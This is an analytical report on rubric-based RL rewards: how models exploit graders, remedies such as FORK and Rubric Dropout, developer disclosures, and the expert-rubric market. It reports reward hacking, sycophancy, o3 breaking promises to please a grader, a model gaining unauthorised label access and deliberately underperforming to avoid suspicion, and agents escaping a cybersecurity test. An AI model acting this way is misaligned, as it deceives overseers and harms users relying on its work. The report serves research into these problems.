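The original model earned 22.6% of the rubric weight, and its answers averaged 2,432 characters. The two general criteria required everything in an answer to be necessary and correct. None of the first four rewards came close to restoring the original model's quality, although Ryu and colleagues had chosen the grader for its agreement with stronger models. So either the imbalance in weights doesn't fully explain the decline, or a language model can't correct the imbalance by setting new weights.

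In an extreme case of padding, the model trained with the ordinary rubric was asked whether allergies cause coughing. It gave a complete answer and signed off "Stay well!", then started again in more detail, and did this several times.

Ryu and colleagues' own reward, FORK, combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the rubric's weight that an answer earns, which is what the ordinary reward measures. Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The basic version combines them with a harmonic mean:

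reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the earlier example about warfarin and ibuprofen, the rubric had three good points worth 5, 3 and 2. Answer A made two of them, and answer B made all three but also falsely claimed that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk. Suppose 4 of A's 5 sentences are necessary and correct, and 6 of B's 20 are.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
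| Recall | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.00 |
| Precision | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 |
| FORK reward | 1.12 ÷ 1.50 = 0.75 | 0.60 ÷ 1.30 = 0.46 |

B would win on recall alone. Under FORK, the false claim lowers B's score even if no criterion mentions it, and so does each sentence of padding. FORK can therefore deal with an incomplete rubric.

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays low if either is low. A correct one-sentence answer that earns 2 of the 10 points has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. An ordinary average would give it 0.60, but the harmonic mean gives it 0.33. When Ryu and colleagues trained a model with the ordinary average, the model earned only 26.2% of the rubric weight.

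A grader decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share. For example, if three sentences warn about bleeding, each gets a third of the credit for that criterion. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and sentences with less credit than that count as unnecessary. In a test on 40 answers, deleting the 40% of sentences ranked least necessary hardly reduced recall.

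Ryu and colleagues report that FORK achieved a win rate of 68.0% on the medical test and 74.1% on HealthBench. The best of the four rewards based on rubric coverage, which added criteria at every step, achieved 10.6% and 22.1%. The improvement over an ordinary rubric was even larger. With a slightly different weighting of precision and recall, FORK also worked on science questions, winning 61.5% of comparisons on one test and 67.1% on another.

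FORK prevented most of the loss in factual accuracy caused by ordinary rubric training, but it didn't make the model more accurate than the original. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated correctness at 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after ordinary rubric training and 4.81 after training with FORK. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73.

A reward based on comparing whole answers worked almost as well as FORK. A model judge assessed whether the new answer was better than the original model's, considering rubric coverage, necessity and correctness together. The model trained with this reward covered less of the rubric, but its win rates were within 3 points of FORK's. With a different judging prompt, it did slightly better than FORK on HealthBench. Much of the gain may come from penalising padding and errors, rather than from FORK's particular way of doing so. Both rewards have an advantage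 in this test because GPT-5.4's main judging instructions included correctness and conciseness as criteria.

FORK gives the grader more work, because it has to split an answer into sentences, match them to criteria, set the threshold and check the facts. Fact-checking is a weak point, as the grader's judgements of factual correctness had a correlation of 0.70 with those of stronger models. A model could still learn to make false claims that the grader marks as correct.

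### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of every rubric at each training step, typically 30% to 50% of the criteria, and scores all answers to the same prompt on the criteria that remain. If a model has learned to satisfy "well organised" by opening every answer with a bulleted list, it earns nothing for doing so when that criterion is removed.

Suppose two answers each score 3 points above the average for their group. The first answer's lead comes from one criterion worth 3 points, and the second's comes from three criteria worth 1 point each. If the software drops each criterion with a probability of one half, the first answer's lead is 3 points half the time and zero otherwise. The second answer's lead is 1 or 2 points three-quarters of the time. Both leads average 1.5 points, but the first varies more, and an unsteady reward slows learning. The researchers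 offer this as intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is why dropout works.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score them every 20 training steps. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on questions outside the training data.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
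| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score. It slowed the decline afterwards, but the science model still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's answers, also gave a slightly worse result, perhaps because the model is learning to exploit those criteria.

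Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when a rubric contains near-duplicates. If a rubric states the same requirement in three ways and the software drops each with a probability of one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together solves this, and it improved the results further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

Dropout mainly reduces the harm from grader error. With half the medical criteria dropped, the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini accepted and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2%, which is still high. Dropout can't penalise a fault that the full rubric omits, but it takes only one line of code and no extra grading. The researchers ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

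### Stopping before quality falls

The same results suggest that stopping training early is a simpler remedy. The model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5 on the science test, about 10 points above the dropout model's average over steps 400–600. A developer who could identify the peak would gain more by stopping there than by continuing with dropout.

The training reward keeps rising after answer quality peaks and starts to fall, so it can't be used to find the peak. One option is to have a stronger model score a sample of answers at regular intervals, as *Rubric Dropout* does with Claude. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so it is affordable for occasional tests but not for scoring every training answer.

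Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require the stronger model. Their "self-internalization gap" compares the model's token probabilities with and without the rubric, averaged over ten answers to each of 300 prompts. All the answers are written with the rubric in view. The closer the gap is to zero, the more closely what the model writes without the rubric resembles what it would write with it.

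The gap can serve as a guide only if the answers written with the rubric stay good, which they did. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores for the model's ordinary answers at between 0.91 and 0.97.

In medical runs with GPT-4o mini, the gap was closest to zero at the step where the panel's scores peaked for the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps before the peak for the model with 32 billion. Stopping there would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward. The benefit was small in these runs, but it could be much larger where quality falls as sharply as it did on the science test in *Rubric Dropout*.

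A developer can't use the gap to detect faults that the rubric omits, because it measures how closely the model's answers resemble those it would write to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model on most prompts.

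### Work without a correct answer

Most remedies for an incomplete rubric depend on facts or a reference answer. FORK requires someone or something to decide whether each sentence is true. In Qin and colleagues' study, the sound rubrics came from a list of claims that a fixed set of documents did or did not support. *CARE* needs a reference answer, which is easier to find for a factual question than for a writing task such as a wedding speech.

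Research reports and some medical and financial advice meet these conditions fairly well, because a grader can compare their claims with sources. Fiction doesn't, because its sentences aren't correct or incorrect in this sense, and a story's best sentence may be one that no criterion requires. Ryu and colleagues' method of comparing whole answers would be easier to adapt to fiction, but the reward would then depend on a model judge's preferences.

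These results weaken premise 4 for factual work. A different formula, used with the same model, data and grader, produced a model that won about two-thirds of its comparisons instead of losing nearly all of them. How easily a model can exploit a rubric reward therefore depends heavily on how the developer builds the reward. But the cheapest remedies, dropout and early stopping, mostly limit the effects of grader error. Dealing with omissions requires extra checks of each answer, repeated attacks on each rubric or good reference answers, which reduces the cost advantage of generated rubrics.

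The evidence comes mostly from small models. Mahmoud and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the models trained with dropout, FORK or cheap graders had at most 8 billion, and stronger models may find exploits that these did not. In those three studies, language models also scored all the trained models. Two people checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's marks for Plesner and colleagues and found no errors, but they checked only whether it had applied the marking criteria correctly, not whether the advice was good.

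A harder test would be to apply the criteria that practising doctors agreed on in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* to a model trained with FORK. This would show whether the model's shorter answers still make clear when someone needs urgent care.

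## How developers describe the choice between coverage and robustness

The remedies reduce exploitation of rubric rewards but don't end it, so a developer still has to decide how much unverifiable work to train on. Each new kind of graded task adds coverage but also gives the model another grader to exploit. OpenAI and DeepSeek made different choices in early 2025, and DeepSeek explained its reasons.

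### A worked trade-off

Suppose customers want 100 types of task, and programs can check 40 of them. A developer can train only on those 40, or can also use graders to train on the other 60. In this invented example, the model improves by 6 points on a graded type if the reward is sound, and gets worse by 4 points if it learns to game the reward. If g is the share of the 60 types that the model games, the average change per type is:

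6 × (1 − g) − 4 × g = 6 − 10g

The result is positive until g reaches 0.6, so wider training has a net benefit as long as the model games fewer than 36 of the 60 types.

This calculation treats all lost points alike, but some losses do more harm than others. A customer can see that an email rambles and rewrite it, but may not notice a false figure in a polished market report and may act on it. If a hidden loss like the second counts as 12 points instead of 4, the average change is 6 − 18g and the limit falls to one third, or 20 types. In general, the limit is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

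The developer can't tell from its own scores which side of the limit it is on. In the table, the grader's scores rise by 6 points on every type, whether or not the gain is real.

| Gamed types, out of 60 | Total gain according to the grader | Real change if losses are visible | Real change if losses are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +360 | +240 | +144 |
| 20 | +360 | +160 | 0 |
| 30 | +360 | +60 | −180 |
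| 36 | +360 | 0 | −288 |
| 48 | +360 | −120 | −504 |

A developer can train on only some of the 60 types. Suppose the model would game 30 of them, with hidden losses, and an independent test identifies 15 of those 30 in advance. Dropping those 15 raises the total from −180 to 0.

### OpenAI's research agent

OpenAI chose wide coverage for deep research, an agent that searches the web for many minutes and writes a report with citations. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the agent on an early version of the reasoning model o3 and trained it by reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Some tasks had known answers, and others were open-ended and came with rubrics. A model that reasons step by step graded both kinds.

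Even when a task had an answer key, a language model checked whether the response matched it. Lyu and colleagues studied judges that did this in mathematics, and some of them accepted answers with no content. A known answer makes a reward more robust only if the grader correctly compares the response with it.

In describing the training, OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks used rubrics, who wrote them or whether the model found ways to exploit the grader. The system card lists six risks and measures against each: malicious instructions on web pages, disallowed content, privacy, running code, bias and false statements. None of them concerns the training reward. The model may still have exploited its grader during training. A system card mainly covers the risks of releasing a product, and OpenAI may have found and fixed such problems before release.

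OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's long, nuanced answers were harder to grade at scale, so it had to adapt several of its existing safety tests. Short factual answers were also difficult to grade. In a test of facts about people, the agent had a measured hallucination rate of 13%, compared with 20% for the earlier model o1. Some of the agent's answers marked wrong were correct, because the answer key was out of date. For instance, the agent might list more of a well-known person's children than the key did.

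An outdated answer key makes a test score a little too low, but if the key were used in training, it would teach the model to prefer the old answer to the one it had found on the web. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened, but it is a risk for any developer that trains a research agent on questions whose answers change.

### DeepSeek's late and limited use of preference rewards

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published a month earlier, was more cautious. DeepSeek used no learned reward models when training R1-Zero on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, because it had found that a model can exploit a learned reward during large-scale reinforcement learning. The company also said that retraining the reward model to keep up would take more computing power and complicate the whole process.

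DeepSeek's released model, R1, also had to answer ordinary requests, for which there were no rules to apply. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek therefore added rewards from models trained to predict which answers are more helpful and which are safe. According to the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, this stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek included the ordinary requests and preference rewards only in the final 400. DeepSeek explains that more steps with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

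The company also published an example in which the helpfulness reward kept rising as a model trained on it, while the model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. The harm spread to a checkable task, whereas in the worked trade-off, gaming a graded task hurts only that task.

DeepSeek could see the harm because programming contests have automatic tests. If the same training had made the model's advice worse, DeepSeek would have had no comparable way to detect it. This is a practical reason to keep running tests with checkable answers during graded training, even when customers care more about the graded work. These tests can't measure the quality of a memo or a story, but they can show that a reward is starting to damage the model in general.

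DeepSeek's schedule works like early stopping. It gives the model less time to find the faults in a learned reward, but also less time to learn from that reward. In 2025, for work without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on examples that people had helped write and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and it called longer training on such work an open problem. Most studies of rubric repair came later, so the company may have changed its mind since.

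### What developers disclose

Other developers have described their choices in less detail or only after something went wrong. The table compares seven cases.

| Developer and model | Reward for unverifiable work | Exploits or side effects disclosed | Safeguards stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research (2025) | Rubric grader, for research reports | None in the account of training | None for the grader |
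| OpenAI, GPT-4o update (2025) | User ratings, for conversation | Sycophancy | New tests, power to block a release |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Learned reward models, for helpfulness and safety | Reward rose as coding got worse | Used only in the last 400 steps |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 (2025) | The model's own comparisons, for writing and open questions | Treats reward hacking as a risk | Rules against it, a check for false claims of compliance |
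| xAI, Grok 4.1 (2025) | Model judges, for style and personality | More sycophancy, cause not identified | Training against sycophancy |
| Meta, character models (2026) | Predicted user reactions, for engagement | Long answers and flattery scored well | Predictions help select examples but are not a direct reward |
| Cursor, Composer (2026) | User behaviour, for code edits | Broken tool calls, needless questions | Monitoring, tests before each release |

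These seven cases are too few to represent the industry, and most are from 2025, but they show how differently developers report on similar problems. Meta, Cursor and DeepSeek explain how a model exploited a reward and what they changed. OpenAI wrote at length about the GPT-4o update after users complained, but only briefly about how it rewarded deep research.

Cursor has disclosed more problems with its rewards than OpenAI has with its rubric rewards, but this does not establish that Cursor's rewards are worse. Cursor may only have looked harder or been more willing to publish what it found. Cursor and Meta also had live users whose behaviour could show that a rising score did not reflect real improvement, whereas a developer that trains a research agent on stored tasks has no such signal unless it builds one.

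None of the seven gives the share of task types on which the model games its reward, which is the figure that matters most in the worked example. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed an exploitation rate that is a step towards this figure. A developer could calculate a similar rate for each type of task and publish it without revealing the rubrics.

### The case for training on many kinds of task

The worked example assumes that a developer adds task types to get better at those tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives another reason for adding them. In *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Patel asked him why AI companies build so many training tasks for skills such as using Slack if models will soon be able to learn on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise to tasks it has never practised, and is not trying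 to teach it every skill.

Amodei compares reinforcement learning with OpenAI's first GPT models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 trained on pages from across the internet and began to do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and now to many other tasks.

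The comparison leaves out a difference that affects robustness. When a model learns to predict text, the correct next token is always known, whether the text is a novel or a tax form, so OpenAI could widen the data without making the training signal less reliable. A developer that moves from mathematics contests to business advice also widens the data, but it has to replace an answer key with someone's judgement. Amodei mentions both objective and more subjective rewards but doesn't explain how Anthropic scores the newer tasks.

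Amodei is slightly less sure that AI will master work that can't be checked than work that can. In the interview, he put the chance of having his "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Part of his remaining doubt was about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. Patel objected that this emphasis on checking suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get good at both kinds of work. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to others, and that the bad outcome would be for many skills to carry over but not all.

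If Amodei is right, premise 2 is weaker than it looked, and graders are less useful. The worked example assumed that a developer gains nothing on the 60 types it doesn't train on. Suppose instead that practice on the 40 checkable types improves each of the other 60 by 2 points. Compared with that, training with a grader adds only 4 points where the reward is sound and loses 6 where the model games it. The share of graded types that the model can game before grader training stops being worthwhile falls from 60% to 40%, or from 33% to 22% with hidden losses.

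If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over strongly to other work, developers have reason to train on a variety of checkable tasks and use graders only for skills that don't transfer. The strength of the carry-over is hard to judge, because Amodei gave no figures in the interview and runs a company that depends on investors believing in it. In Epoch AI's tests nine months later, the best models were still weak at choosing the key findings of a study, which fits Amodei's picture of partial transfer.

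### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

Besides skills that carry over from one task to another, a model might learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and set out to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team is from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

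A reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from an honest one because they usually act alike. If the grader rewards honesty, both tell the truth. Their behavior differs only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what its users or developers want.

Højmark and colleagues use training to give a model beliefs about what its grader rewards. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then take the same test, and the difference in their behaviour shows how much the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

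In one test, the model can complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise it made to a supervisor. The researchers ran this test on two saved versions of o3, one from earlier and one from later in a training run that was meant to increase its capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
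|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It often made the choice openly in its written reasoning.

The 87% was close to the rate at which the later version broke promises before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour. The difference between the two conditions came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers also suspect that both sets of documents pushed the model towards honesty by mentioning it so often, so the gap between the conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

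A second set of tests used morally neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied from test to test. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit rewards had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

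Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking that other developers have disclosed. According to Anthropic, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

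The main o3 result comes from one company's training run without the safety training that a released model would get. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it doesn't overturn the original finding, but it does suggest that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

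### More variety for the same computing power

Højmark and colleagues doubt that training on more varied tasks is enough to stop reward-seeking. Adding tasks where a bad habit fails is a usual remedy for that habit, but a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too, so training will not discourage reward-seeking.

More varied training might even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. The team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research.

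Suppose a developer can run 12,000 training attempts. If it divides them evenly among 10 types of task, each type gets 1,200, which may be enough for the model to learn a good method for every type. With 1,000 types, each gets only 12. A method that suits one type then has 12 chances to earn a reward, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards has 12,000, because it applies to every type.

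*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the same hypothesis based on a toy model. In that model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant, but it takes more variety if the language model is less likely to think about its reward at the start. The toy model only shows that this effect follows from its assumptions, so the post can't establish how much variety it would take in a real training run.

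Useful general habits, such as reading the instructions carefully and checking one's own work, also help on all 1,000 types, and this is the kind of generalisation Amodei hopes for. A careful model and a reward-seeking one may score equally well on a task with a sound reward, but the reward-seeking model scores higher when the reward is faulty. So robust rewards may matter more the more widely a developer trains.

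Neither result is specific to rubrics. Højmark and colleagues tie the trend to reinforcement learning in general, and the prediction about variety would apply equally to 1,000 types of coding task with automatic tests. The findings therefore don't show that a developer should prefer checks to graders, but they do point to a drawback of coverage that the worked example left out. If wider training also made the model 1 point worse on each of the 40 checkable types, the developer would break even at 32 gamed types instead of 36.

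### How far the effects spread

Some evidence suggests that bad habits learned from faulty rewards stay within graded tasks. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which could be exploited or were impossible to do honestly. This model cheated readily on tests and benchmarks. It refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, as the normal model did, but it would agree to such requests if a prompt told it that it was being graded and a grader was clearly visible.

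The essay calls this potentially great news, because the harm from faulty training tasks would stay within tasks of that kind. It is less reassuring for a developer that wants more coverage. As more letters, reports and requests for advice become training tasks with rubrics, the model's ordinary work will more closely resemble its graded work, and it is unknown whether the separation would hold then. Qi and colleagues' model learned to cheat on tasks that resembled tests, unlike a user's question about a mortgage.

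The same essay reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and reinforcement learning expert, distinguishes automatic graders from graders that apply a rubric. As the essay's author understands it, a model can hack the first kind outright but can only flatter or massage the second. Schulman thinks models correctly recognise that people are more like the second kind, so they behave worse towards people in subtler ways.

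If that is right, cheating is harder to detect when the reward comes from rubric graders than when it comes from checks. A model that cheats on a coding test by altering the test leaves evidence that a programmer can find. A model that has learned to please rubric graders may write a reassuring report that leaves out its weakest point, with nothing to show the customer that it is missing. In the worked example, this difference raises the loss from 4 points to 12. It would make graded training less attractive even if models exploited rubrics no more often than checks.

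Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of conversations about subjects such as health, education and law to a model's normal reinforcement learning. The reward favoured traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered areas including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health.

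No program can fully check whether a reply is fair or suitably humble, so this seems to be a case where wider coverage made a model more trustworthy. The tests were benchmarks, which a reward-seeking model might do well on by recognising what they measure. But OpenAI's researchers also found that the training made the model harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful further training, which is some evidence that it did more than raise test scores.

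### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, sees the pursuit of high scores as a danger far beyond bad reports. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the lectures and an introduction, which summarises his argument that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

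Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking in a personal capacity, told the audience that no quantitative model could give the probability of a takeover and that any number was a subjective opinion. Christiano put the chance at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and lower if they took more care.

Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano linked this to rewards. Training moves a model towards behaviour that scores higher, so the model may learn to look for loopholes instead of following people's intentions. It may then treat the restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles. One of the incidents behind the warning was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

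In October, Christiano had linked the danger to coverage. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes the view that incidents like this had so far caused very small harms, but that more powerful systems "trained on a broader distribution of tasks" might cause irreversible ones. Amodei wants a broader range of tasks to improve generalisation, while Christiano fears that harmful behaviour might generalise too. Both could be right, since a model can become more capable across many kinds of work and also more inclined to pursue its score.

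According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond those generations, he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

If a risk of this kind meant that gaming on a single task type could lose 600 points instead of 12, one gamed type among the 60 would outweigh the 354 points gained on the other 59. Better graders would then have to prevent almost all exploitation before wider training was worthwhile. But the same would be true of the 40 types that programs can check, because models exploit tests too, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time.

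## Whether customer demand is what drives the choice of reward

Premise 5 is that developers adopt rewards from rubrics, model judges and user ratings because customers want the work these rewards train models to do. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update of GPT-4o partly because users liked it, so customers can influence a release. It is harder to tell whether customers also influence what a developer trains on, because developers rarely explain such choices, but what developers buy gives some indication.

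### What developers pay for

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) cites an estimate by the financial data company PitchBook that the business of having experts grade and correct AI models is worth at least $17 billion. That figure probably covers much more than rubrics. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that, at about that time, Mercor's sales were running at over $500 million a year and Surge AI's were close to $1 billion. Together, two of the biggest sellers of expert work therefore account for less than a tenth of the total.

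In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced sales of $250 million in the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year. Forbes values Surge AI at about $24 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026).

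Mercor's annual rate overstates what the company has earned so far. Sacra, which tracks private companies, estimates that customers paid Mercor $614 million in the first half of 2026. Contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills (Outlook Business, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*), which would leave the company with $184–246 million.

Developers also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a sales program, that come with tasks and a grader for each task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

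Barber and Denain also cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, Wing VC estimated that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year with sellers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would bring it to only $250 million.

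| Figure | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | $614 million | Customers' payments, before contractors' share | Sacra |
| Mercor, November 2026 | $3 billion a year | One month's sales times 12 | NDTV |
| Surge AI, early 2026 | About $1 billion a year | An outside estimate of revenue | Kourabi and Patel |
| Anthropic, from September 2025 | Over $1 billion | A budget under discussion | Barber and Denain |
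| Anthropic, 2025 contracts | Tens of millions a year | An outside estimate for coding and computer use | Wing VC |

These sums are small compared with the cost of computing power. Barber and Denain give a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. A developer can therefore afford to buy rubrics in a field without being sure that customers there will pay for the results.

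### How a developer commissions a rubric

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of the people who do this work for *You Could Be Next*, a report in The Verge and New York Magazine. Longreads describes the work as a way to extract expertise from one entire profession after another.

Developers often place an order after finding a weakness in their model. A developer whose model is poor at chemistry, for example, asks a company such as Mercor for chemists. Each chemist writes a question that someone might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a rubric, which is a checklist of what makes the answer good. In one project that Dzieza describes, this took several hours per question. Other workers review the rubrics or use them to grade a chatbot's answers. The developer, whom the workers know only as "the client", trains on the first batch and looks at the effect before it orders more, changes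 the instructions or cancels the project.

El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the work of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, on one such project. Kozak's team of 40 writes tasks based on fictional cases. In one task, the model must write the developmental history of a pupil who needs special support, using interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds more information. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of this work as from 40 hours with real families.

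Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that pay varies by profession, with rates of up to $250 an hour for dermatologists and $150 for poets. Foody justifies the poets' rate by saying that a model can apply what it learns from them for billions of users.

Some orders are only for tasks that the model fails. One linguist told Dzieza about submitting three or four rubrics a week until late 2025, when the models had improved so much that even one a week was hard. The project ended soon afterwards.

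High pay does not guarantee careful work. A communications expert told Bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that workers were not paid for tasks that ran over, while the rubrics kept changing. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose target time fell from eight hours to three and a half. The expert then used chatbots to write the prompts, which the company forbids. A developer who pays for human expertise may therefore get some text written by a language model, with that model's blind spots.

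### What the purchases say about motive

Some of the buying follows commercial value. Foody told Gold that Mercor's customers most often want software engineers, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law. Palazzolo reports in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'* that the two companies are teaching models to use Salesforce's sales software, Zendesk's customer support software and Cerner's health records. Businesses already pay for all three products.

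Foody comes close to stating premise 5 in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 interview. He said that AI researchers had concentrated on academic tests that were "wholly disconnected from the outcomes that customers actually care about". Mercor chooses tasks for its own benchmark by asking hundreds of experts in each field how they divide their working hours, which it treats as a proxy for what customers will pay for. The experts then write prompts and rubrics to match. Foody also said rubrics were the data he would most like to have for teaching a model poetry.

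Foody sells rubrics, so it helps his business if developers believe that customers need them. A founder who sells environments gave Barber and Denain a more complicated account. This founder expected a boom in office tasks such as filing expense reports, because developers look for work that is both valuable and "quantifiable". If that is right, developers start with the work customers will pay for and choose the tasks they can score most reliably. A program can score many office tasks, for example by comparing a spreadsheet with a reference solution. Demand would then lead partly to more checks by programs, contrary to the argument.

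Other purchases are hard to connect with revenue. Business Insider (2026) obtained a spreadsheet of occupations for a project OpenAI ran through Handshake, another supplier of expert contractors. Its 439 rows included commercial pilots, soil scientists and sculptors. Kourabi and Patel also report rising spending on photography, music and design. Few of these trades are likely to become large customers for a language model. Dario Amodei's reason for adding tasks, that variety helps a model generalise, explains such a list better than demand does. However, a company with hundreds of millions of users may also want to cover everything they might ask.

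We also can't tell from a purchase whether the developer used it for training or evaluation. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), developers use the same rubrics for both. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, which would make benchmarks 5–9% of the total. But that is one seller's impression, and it is about the number of requests rather than the money spent.

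A developer may buy a rubric for training and never use it as a reward. It can instead use the rubric to pick out good answers and train the model to imitate them. Barber and Denain asked a founder how much customers used environments for this and how much for reinforcement learning, and the founder said it would be hard to answer.

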